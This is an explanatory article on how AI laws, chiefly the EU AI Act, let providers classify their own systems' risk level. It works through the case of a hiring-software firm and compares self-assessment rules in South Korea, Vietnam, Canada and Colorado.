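# Self-assessment of AI risk by providers, and the software that helps firms classify their own systems

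## What does it mean for a firm to classify its own AI system?

In AI regulation, self-classification means letting the firm that builds an AI system decide which legal risk class the system belongs to. Many AI laws are risk-based, which means they put few or no duties on systems that can do little harm and heavier duties on systems that can do a lot. A spam filter and a program that scores loan applicants might use the same technique, but under a risk-based law the maker of the spam filter has almost nothing to do, while the maker of the loan program has to test it, document it and build in human oversight.

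*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) calls this the dominant approach to AI governance worldwide. It finds that the European, Chinese and American versions all rest on the premise that somebody can assess a system's risk before it goes into use. The fullest version is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) divides the Act into three levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems that must meet mandatory requirements, and minimal-risk systems that the Act leaves unregulated. Levy and Perl count a fourth level, for systems subject only to transparency duties. Most disputes about self-classification concern the lower boundary of the high-risk class, because that is where the expensive duties begin.

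*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the parties involved. A provider is a firm or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products once they are on sale, and it can overrule the provider.

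Suppose a small firm sells software that sorts job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The law is meant to protect the applicants, who have no part in the classification. The software is high-risk by default because recruitment is on the EU's list of sensitive uses, but the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. The firm would like to call its product a preparatory aid, on the grounds that the software organizes the applications and a person reads them.

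Whether software that "sorts" job applications is high-risk depends on what the sorting involves. It could mean filing each application under the right vacancy or putting the best candidates at the top. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, treats a tool that organises CV information into a database for recruiters to search as exempt. It classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. A firm might describe the same product both ways, promising recruiters the right people first in its brochure but writing about structuring incoming documents in its manual.

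### The class and the check

A firm with a system like this faces two decisions that people often confuse. The first is classification, which determines whether the software is high-risk. The second is conformity assessment, which applies only to high-risk systems and determines whether they meet the requirements for that class. A law can leave either decision to the firm or give it to someone else.

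| Decision | Left to the firm | Given to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Which class does the system belong to? | Self-classification: the firm reads the law and places its own product | A public authority assigns the class |
| Does a high-risk system meet the requirements? | Conformity self-assessment, which the EU Act calls internal control | A notified body, an independent organisation with official authorisation, examines the system |

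The EU legislature wrote the list of sensitive uses, and the provider decides whether its product falls under any of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this decision a "self-assessment" for which the provider is responsible, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements.

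Part of the confusion comes from the Act, which links the two decisions in one case. An AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a machine, is high-risk if other EU law already requires an outside conformity check of that product, so the need for an outside check helps determine the class. Stand-alone software such as the application sorter is classified first, and its class then determines the check.

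A firm classifies its system before it does a conformity assessment. If it puts its product in the high-risk class and then does a sloppy assessment, it has at least accepted the duties, and an inspector can check its technical file against them. If it decides that the product is not high-risk, it never does the assessment. Placing a system in a lower class than the rules require is usually called underclassification, and it is more serious than most errors about the requirements because it removes all of them at once.

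### Who does the assessing

Specialists in product testing sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment the maker examines its own product. In a second-party assessment a customer, or someone else with an interest in using the product, does it: the supermarket chain might send its own staff to test the sorter before signing the contract. A third-party assessment comes from an organisation that is independent of both maker and user, such as a notified body. (Independence here means having no stake in the product. The maker commonly chooses the assessor and pays its fee all the same.)

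Self-classification and internal control are both first-party assessments. The market surveillance authority, by contrast, normally checks a selection of products after they have been sold and does not certify them in advance.

### Where self-declaration comes from

The EU used this arrangement for other products before it regulated AI. Until the mid-1980s, European law on goods mostly set detailed technical rules for each product, and the member states had to agree on them unanimously. Legislators often doubted that manufacturers would be rigorous about health and safety, and in some sectors public authorities issued the certificates themselves. This system was slow. A 1979 judgment of the Court of Justice had also narrowed the grounds on which one country could keep out goods lawfully sold in another, so governments needed some basis for trusting products they had never examined.

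The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) set out the New Approach, under which legislation would lay down only the "essential requirements" for a product, mostly about safety. European standards bodies would write the technical detail. Manufacturers did not have to follow those standards, but authorities had to presume that a product made to the standards also met the law. To show that it had followed them, a manufacturer could produce a third party's certificate, a third party's test results, or its own declaration, unless the law for that type of product narrowed the choice. As a general rule, member states could not inspect goods before sale, but they could make spot checks on the market. An authority with good grounds for doubting a product's safety could demand the manufacturer's test data, and a refusal was sufficient reason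 to doubt the declaration.

Under this system, a manufacturer uses the CE mark to indicate that its product conforms to EU law. ICAEW (2022), the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists machinery, gas appliances, toys and drones among the goods that carry it. The mark is backed by a declaration of conformity. ERA, the EU's railway agency, explains in *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)* that an individual working for the manufacturer or its authorised representative signs the document and states his or her function. An outside body has to examine some of these goods before the declaration is signed, but for many others the manufacturer relies on its own checks.

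The 1985 arrangement is an imperfect precedent for AI for two reasons. First, it let manufacturers declare their own conformity when they followed standards written by others. Where no standard existed, or where the manufacturer preferred its own method, the Council wanted an attestation from an independent body. The standards for AI are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Second, the AI standards cover the Act's requirements, not the choice of class. For that choice, a firm has the text of the Act and the Commission's guidelines, which were a draft in May 2026 and will not be binding even in their final form.

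The other difference is what the manufacturer declared, which in 1985 was conformity. A toymaker also had to work out whether its product fell under the rules for toys, but this was usually clear from looking at the product. The class of an AI system depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Nobody can determine that from the software alone, because the same ranking function might order job applicants or holiday photographs.

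### Why let the firm decide?

Supporters of self-classification usually argue first that a firm knows its own system best. A firm whose software sorts applications knows what the software does with each one, which fields it reads and what it was built for. An outsider would have to begin by asking the firm.

A firm's knowledge of its product is a good reason to have it supply the facts, but a weaker reason to have it draw the conclusion, because the same knowledge helps it describe the product flatteringly. The firm's knowledge also has gaps. It may know little about the law, and it may not know how the supermarket's recruiters use the list on their screens, such as whether they scroll past the first page.

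The argument that authorities lack the capacity to classify every system themselves is harder to rebut. Providers have to classify a system before it goes on the market, so if an authority made the decision instead, every product in a sensitive area would have to wait for an official to review it, including the many that turn out to be harmless. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, as the European Parliament and Council note, and a long wait would hurt a firm with a dozen people and one product more than it would hurt a multinational. With so many products to review, some reliance on firms' own judgement looks unavoidable.

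But the capacity argument assumes that the spot checks happen. The 1985 ministers replaced inspection before sale with inspection after it, and critics of the AI Act doubt that the later inspection will take place. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who complains that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Nobody can yet check whether the critics are right, because the high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026, will now apply only from 2 December 2027.

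### Error, wishful reading and evasion

Suppose the sorting firm's software does rank candidates, but the firm classifies it as a preparatory aid. The firm might have reached that classification in different ways.

The firm might have made an honest mistake. Its founders read that preparatory tools are exempt, saw that a recruiter makes every decision, and concluded that their tool was exempt. A firm without a lawyer can easily confuse the grounds for exemption, since even the Commission's staff seem to have done so. Their page of recruitment examples exempts a searchable CV database as a "narrow procedural" task but cites the point of the Act that covers preparatory tasks, which is a separate ground.

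Or the founders might have reasoned their way to the answer they wanted. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A person who wants a conclusion to be true looks for support, stops when there is enough of it, and sincerely believes that the search was fair. The founders know that the high-risk class would delay them by a year. They ask "can we call this preparatory?" and decide that they can, although the legal test is whether it *is* preparatory.

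Or they know perfectly well that the product is high-risk and write the opposite. That is deliberate evasion.

In each case, the file contains the same claims, that the software performs a preparatory task and that a human recruiter assesses every application, along with a paragraph of reasons. Such a file records a conclusion and the arguments for it, but not whether the arguments came before the conclusion or what the author left out. Evidence that could distinguish the cases is usually found in earlier drafts, messages between the founders, and the sales team's promises to the supermarket.

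The difficulty remains even when a firm puts numbers on the risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues show that "probability" can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose the sorter ranks a good application too low because of the candidate's disability once in every 50,000 applications. Measured per application, the probability of harm is 0.002 per cent. If the product handles 200,000 applications a year, the probability of at least one such case is about 98 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a firm can choose which to report. It can also avoid gathering data, because on one common statistical view a harm that nobody has observed has an estimated probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation "risk hacking" and warn that it could lead to underclassification. However, a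 firm with no statistician might choose the same figure in good faith.

A firm seeking the EU's preparatory-task exemption probably has more room for manoeuvre in how it describes the system's task than in any numbers it provides. The European Commission takes the view in its draft that the Act's listed conditions decide whether a system is exempt, without a separate estimate of how much harm it might do.

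A firm and a regulator may also disagree in good faith about the class of a borderline product without either being wrong, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority and it may not have ruled on such a product yet. The term "underclassification" is therefore fair only where the rules give an answer.

### When software gives the answer

Firms increasingly classify their systems using compliance assistants, software that helps them find a system's risk class or show that they meet the rules. The simplest are online questionnaires, while more elaborate ones use a language model to read a description of the product and propose a class. Both kinds rely on what the firm types in.

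A firm tells a classification assistant that its software "ranks applicants by fit", and the assistant classifies it as high-risk. The firm changes the phrase to "organises applications for review", and the assistant now classifies the same software as not high-risk. This is result shopping, which means rewording the input, or switching tools or assessors, until a favourable verdict appears. Rewording is a legitimate correction if the new description fits the product better than the old one did, for example because the software never ranked anyone and the first description was careless.

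The firm might then file the favourable report and tell the supermarket, or an inspector, that an independent tool found the product not to be high-risk. This is tool laundering, which means citing a software verdict as neutral support for a class the firm steered the tool towards. It can happen without shopping, because founders who have already convinced themselves that "organises" is the right word will enter it the first time, get the verdict they hoped for, and cite it in good faith.

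## How does the EU AI Act let providers decide whether a system is high-risk?

The classification rules in Article 6 of the AI Act determine whether the founders may call their application sorter an organising tool. According to the official online text, the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk either as part of a product that EU law already regulates or because its use appears on a list of sensitive uses. Providers can claim an exemption only for systems in the second group. They make this assessment alone or with help from software such as the Commission's online checker.

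A product can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system. The Act's definition, which the European Commission repeats in its draft guidelines, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that has learned from past hiring decisions which CVs look promising meets this definition, while software that sorts applications by date of arrival probably does not.

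### The product route

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the EU's rules on medical devices, so software that calculates the dose for an infusion pump would probably qualify. The application sorter is not part of any regulated product, so the founders can move on to the list.

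Makers of lifts or pumps have a harder time because they need to know what counts as a safety component. The July 2026 amendment, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition. The legislature found the old one unclear and thought it might cover too many systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the official statement of reasons. Under the new wording, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control, and has no bearing on safety, does not qualify.

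This gives the provider more say, since the recitals let the provider determine the system's purpose. But under the amendment, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose. A program that times a lift's stops to shorten the wait would normally fall outside the class, but it is included if a fault could start the lift with the doors open.

Two smaller changes also narrow the product route. An outside assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The legislature also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's classification rule still applies but almost none of its other provisions do. The Commission must write the corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

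### The list of uses

The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so working in one of them is not enough to make a system high-risk. For employment, the uses include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Software that sorts job applications is on the list under almost any honest description, but software that calculates holiday pay is not, even though personnel departments might use both.

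A provider who accepts that the use is on the list but claims the exemption has to document that claim and register the product. A provider who concludes that the use is not on the list has neither duty. The sorting firm could hardly argue that its use is unlisted, but a firm that sells a general tool for classifying text, without saying what kind of text, might try. There would then be no register entry to show that it had considered the question.

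### The four conditions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. Each could fit some version of the supermarket chain's software.

| Condition | A version that could meet it | A change that would probably defeat it |
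|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It files each application under the vacancy number that the applicant typed in | It picks the vacancy by judging what the applicant would be good at |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview notes | It adds its own recommendation to the notes |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | It shows head office that one branch has begun rejecting far more applicants than it used to | It reverses the branch's decisions by itself |
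| It performs a task preparatory to a listed assessment | It translates applications and makes them searchable | It puts the best candidates at the top |

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A sorter that scores applicants for "fit" is profiling them, because the score predicts how well each would do the job. The founders could have classified that version of the product sooner by checking for profiling first, since it is high-risk whatever "preparatory" means.

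Software that only files job applications by vacancy number does not evaluate applicants. Classification is harder if the software calculates each applicant's years of relevant experience from a CV and recruiters then sort by that figure, because judging which experience is relevant may already be an evaluation. The Act does not say where extraction ends and profiling begins, and the provider makes the first decision.

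### How the exemption arose

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no such exemption, so every use on the list was high-risk. The member states found this too broad, and in December 2022 their common position left out systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision.

The European Parliament proposed a different filter in June 2023. A listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, which would then have had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and put it on sale before that period ended could have been fined. Providers would still have made the first judgement, but the authority would have had a chance to review it before customers used the product.

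The negotiators dropped the notification in the autumn of 2023 and settled on a list of conditions that providers apply themselves. According to press reports, Parliament's own legal service objected in an October opinion that the conditions fit poorly with the law's aim of dealing with significant risk and would create legal uncertainty. The conditions describe kinds of task, but a system that performs a modest task can still do a lot of damage.

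The final wording still has that problem, because it can be read in two ways. It may require a system to meet a condition and also be low in risk, or it may treat any system that meets a condition as low in risk. The Commission's draft guidelines take the second view, which is much easier for a small firm to apply. But suppose a filing tool cannot read certain accented letters and drops the applications that contain them into a folder nobody opens, so applicants with Polish or Vietnamese names never get an interview. Under the second view, the tool could still count as low-risk because its task is narrow and procedural.

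Under a notification requirement, an authority that received thousands of notices but lacked the staff to read them would have let most of the three-month periods expire, and firms could then have cited its silence as a kind of approval.

### Why a disclaimer does not settle the matter

All four conditions depend on what the system is *intended* to do. Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, the founders cannot settle that question by writing "This product must not be used to rank candidates" in the terms of service if the rest of the firm's material suggests that the product is meant for ranking them.

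The firm's marketing counts towards the intended purpose as much as its manual does. If the brochure promises recruiters "the right people first" and the sales demonstration opens with a ranked list, the provider has presented the product as a ranking tool, and a contrary sentence in the terms of service does not change that. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all the materials.

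The same draft also covers firms that sell a general text tool without mentioning recruitment. If a firm's materials present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. This partly closes the gap for firms that never mention the list, although an authority still has to find the product first.

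An exclusion counts if it is genuine and consistent. If the firm sells a plain filing tool, says so everywhere, and the supermarket uses it to rank people anyway, that use falls outside the intended purpose. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The original firm must normally give this new provider technical documentation and help, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

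The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing guidelines on high-risk classification. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the final version was due by the end of the year, but it appears not to have been adopted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists the Commission's recent work on the Act but no final classification guidelines. Firms that classify their products now are relying on a draft, and the Commission directs those in doubt to its AI Act Service Desk and the national authorities.

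### What an exempted provider has to do

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. Article 6 does not specify a format, and the provider submits the document only if a national authority asks for it. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems. Parliament and the Council kept it, describing it in the recitals as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the entry by deleting two points from section B of Annex VIII, which lists what the provider of an exempted system must submit. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* preserves the deleted wording. Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered its system not to be high-risk, and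 point 9 required the member states where the system was on sale.

The public therefore no longer sees a summary of the provider's grounds. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still lists the provider's details and those of any representative, the product's name, its intended purpose, the condition that the provider relies on, and whether the product is still on the market. A rejected applicant who looked up the sorter could learn that its maker calls the task preparatory, but not why. The applicant could still compare the stated purpose with the maker's brochure, which is probably the most useful check left to an outsider.

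The recitals justify the cut by the cost of compliance, but this is hard to believe for point 7, because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway and could have taken a one-paragraph summary from it. The loss of point 9 inconveniences the authorities. An official in Lisbon can no longer tell from an entry whether the product is on sale in Portugal, although entries for high-risk systems still include that information.

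Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section of the database and hold even less, since they omit the condition relied on. (Article 49 still asks for point 9 in these entries, a point that no longer exists. The drafters seem to have missed the cross-reference.)

### When an authority disagrees

*Article 80* (2024) lets a market surveillance authority overturn the provider's classification. If the authority has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines will matter in practice even though they are not binding. If it finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make it meet all the requirements and may set a deadline. It also tells the Commission and the other member states if the system is used outside the authority's own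 country.

The provider is fined if it misses the deadline. It can also be fined at once if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A firm that made an honest mistake can therefore avoid a fine by correcting it in time.

This treats honest error and evasion sensibly, but it doesn't make clear how to treat motivated reasoning. The founders who convinced themselves that their system's task was "preparatory" wanted to avoid the requirements and also believed what they wrote. The wording gives an authority little help in deciding whether that is circumvention. The authority must also show the provider's purpose, which will rarely be clear from the written assessment in the file.

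The maximum fine is lower for small firms than for large ones. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, puts it at EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm. If the sorting firm turns over EUR 2 million a year, its maximum fine is EUR 60,000. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to EUR 7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, so the same firm would face at most EUR 20,000.

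The EUR 15 million band also omits the exempted provider's duties to document and to register. It covers only a list of named duties, which for providers are mainly the obligations that come with a high-risk system. Each member state has to set penalties for breaches of the omitted duties, and these may vary a good deal between countries.

Some providers will answer to the Commission instead of a national authority. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or group made both the model and the system. The AI Office also has exclusive supervision of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers don't cover AI in regulated products or critical infrastructure, or certain systems in policing, finance and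 the courts. For example, the national authority supervises the founders if they build their sorter on a model licensed from OpenAI, but the AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a sorter of its own.

AI Office officials can enter premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and order a company to keep documents and give access to its systems. They might use these powers to find earlier drafts and internal messages that show whether the company classified its system honestly. The AI Office can fine a company for infringing any provision that applies to it, including those missing from the list, and can add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to comply. A national authority that suspects such a company can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months on whether it will act.

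### Checking a system that is high-risk

If the founders give up on the exemption and accept that their sorter is high-risk, they have to show that it meets the requirements. In most cases, the Act leaves this to the provider too. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, go through internal control without a notified body.

Annex VI describes the procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and the like) complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the product meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that it designed and built the product as documented. After that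 it signs the declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider looks at the file at this stage, so the founders would not face an examiner before sale if they accepted the high-risk classification. They would, however, have to meet the requirements and create a record that an inspector could later hold them to.

Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of, say, a face recognition system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request) or common specifications set by the Commission. If these do not exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the documentation. The provider can choose any notified body, except that for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions,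 a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

At present the exception would cover nearly every biometric provider. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. As more standards appear, more biometric providers will be able to do without the notified body.

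For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. A product counts for Article 6(1) only if that law requires a third-party assessment, but some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. An AI system can therefore be classed as high-risk even though no third party assesses it. The 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers can still assess their own products when these contain a high-risk AI component, provided that the standards or common specifications they apply also cover all the AI requirements.

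A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again. Software that keeps learning after sale is exempt if the provider described the changes in advance. The present arrangement is to some extent provisional, because the Commission may extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

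### From when the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the classification rules along with the requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, the reasons for the delay were late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment did not postpone the registration article, but a provider has to register only after reaching a conclusion under Article 6(3), so on the natural reading nobody needs to register yet.

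The dates also exempt many older products. A system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its provider makes significant changes to its design, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, once a single unit has lawfully gone on sale, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. If the founders sell one copy of the sorter in November 2027, they can go on selling that version for years. Software changes often, and the provider will again be the first to decide whether a new release is a significant change of design.

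### How much is left to judgement

The best-known attempt to measure how hard it is to classify systems comes from appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI. In a study published in March 2023, it tried to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary company functions such as marketing, purchasing and production. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could thus have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk.

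The comparison with the Commission's estimate is weak because appliedAI did not draw a random sample of all the AI in Europe, and it works with large companies that had reason to show that the draft law reached too far. The more important finding is that the classifiers could not settle 40 per cent of the systems, even though they knew the law, had time to study it and had no product of their own waiting for launch. A founder under pressure to ship will meet the same doubtful cases and have much stronger reasons to decide that they are not high-risk.

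The study also predates the final Act, so the exemption did not cause its unclear cases. Many of them concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The new definition of a safety component may settle some of the product cases, but the exemption makes classifying employment systems more complicated. Under the 2021 proposal, the founders only had to compare their sorter with the list. Now they must also decide whether it prepares for a recruiter's judgement or makes part of that judgement.

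## Which other AI rules depend on the developer's own judgement?

If the founders sell their application sorter outside the EU, they will have to classify it again. In South Korea, they must decide whether it is "high-impact"; in Vietnam, which of three risk levels it belongs to; and in Colorado, from January 2027, whether it "materially influences" a decision about someone. In New York City, their customer must decide instead. The organisation that makes or uses the system nearly always makes the first judgement, but the rules differ in how much of it anyone else can see.

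| Rules | Who decides | What the decider files | Who can overrule | What a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The firm, unless it asks the science ministry | Nothing, unless it asks | The science ministry | Up to KRW 30 million for not telling users, or for disobeying an order |
| Vietnam's AI law | The provider, or an assessment body | A notification, if the class is medium or high | State inspectors | Legal responsibility for an inaccurate or dishonest class |
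| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The government department that uses the system | A completed questionnaire, which it publishes | The Treasury Board's secretariat | No fine |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The developer and the deployer | Notices to consumers, if the law covers the tool | The state attorney general | Nothing before 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | A bias audit on its own website, if the law covers the tool | The city's consumer agency | USD 500 to 1,500 per violation per day |

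### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with the decree that fills in its details. Its "high-impact" class covers systems that significantly affect people's safety or fundamental rights in areas the Act names. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, these include healthcare, energy supply, nuclear safety, and recruitment and loan assessments that materially affect a person's rights and obligations. The founders could therefore repeat the argument they made in Europe, that the software only organises, leaving the decision to a recruiter.

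Under Article 33 of the Act, a firm must review whether its system is high-impact before deploying it. If it is unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT for confirmation. Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that, under the draft decree, the ministry would answer within 30 days, after weighing the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible infringement of fundamental rights. Asking is optional, so a firm that suspects the ministry would classify its system as high-impact can rely on its own review instead. The ministry will not see that review unless it later investigates the firm.

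DLA Piper lists no fine for a mistaken review. But a firm that wrongly decides its product is not high-impact will also fail to tell users that they are dealing with high-impact AI, which carries a fine of up to KRW 30 million (roughly USD 20,000). It will probably have skipped the required safety measures as well, but the minister can fine it for that only if it disobeys an order to put things right.

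The ministry also planned a guidance period before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, so a wrong self-assessment may not have cost any Korean firm money yet. An analysis of the draft decree from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticized the government for favoring industrial promotion so heavily that the law's regulatory functions were largely symbolic.

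Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 March 2026 and gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply. A decree that followed in May requires providers to classify each system before use. The Vietnamese site index.vn reports that the decree also makes providers responsible for the accuracy and honesty of the result. The founders who convinced themselves that the word "preparatory" applied would have given an inaccurate answer, though perhaps honestly. A provider can also hand the classification to a conformity assessment body, according to the law firm Viet An Law.

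The high-risk level depends on a list that the prime minister has to issue, and only listed systems will face the strictest requirements. The list was still pending in June 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The medium level is for systems that might mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low-risk. Unless the list includes recruitment software, the sorter would probably be low-risk however much it influenced hiring, because applicants do not mistake it for a person.

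Providers notify the science ministry of systems they have classified as medium- or high-risk. If a provider wrongly classifies a system as low-risk, the system attracts no attention until something goes wrong.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they want to automate administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit. A numerical score calculated from the answers determines the system's classification. The requirement does not bind private firms, but the questionnaire resembles those that firms use under other laws, and its scoring rules are public.

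The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the calculation. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in all, and 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level:

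| Share of maximum score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 per cent | I, little to no impact |
| 26 to 50 per cent | II, moderate impact |
| 51 to 75 per cent | III, high impact |
| 76 to 100 per cent | IV, very high impact |

Suppose a department's system scores 90 out of 169 points for risk, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If the department has also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent, the deduction lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would stay at Level III. A single answer, such as one about audit trails, can therefore change which requirements apply, and a department that sees the running total will know which answer makes the difference.

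Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but generous for risk. Questions about data account for 55 of the 169 risk points, and a team that has never looked into where its data came from will score lower than one that looked and found problems. If the department in the example could honestly answer "unknown" to questions that had added 20 points to its score, its raw score would fall to 70, or 41 per cent, and it would reach Level II without any mitigation.

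The level determines what the rules require. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for the deduction, but the system was at Level I without it, where the rules require neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

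The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official responsible for the programme to complete and publish the assessment before the system goes into production. The official must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The department fills in the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, so a reader with both versions could see which answers had changed. The secretariat's technology office oversees compliance. These rules don't guarantee that the answers are true, but publication lets outsiders dispute particular answers, which is hard to do with a firm's unpublished conclusion that its system is harmless.

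### Colorado changes its test

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law, but it repealed the law before it took effect. The original law regulated "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and it faced industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general then promised not to enforce it while its replacement was pending.

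The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the high-risk category and covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It will apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The attorney general must issue disclosure rules by the same date.

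The new test leaves the founders with much the same question as the EU's exemption, which also depends on material influence, but the new law requires less paperwork. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee of legislators, and notes that impact assessments are no longer required. An impact assessment takes time and money, so small firms had reason to object. It also makes a firm write down how it expects its system to affect people. An investigator could later compare that record with the firm's claims about the system's influence.

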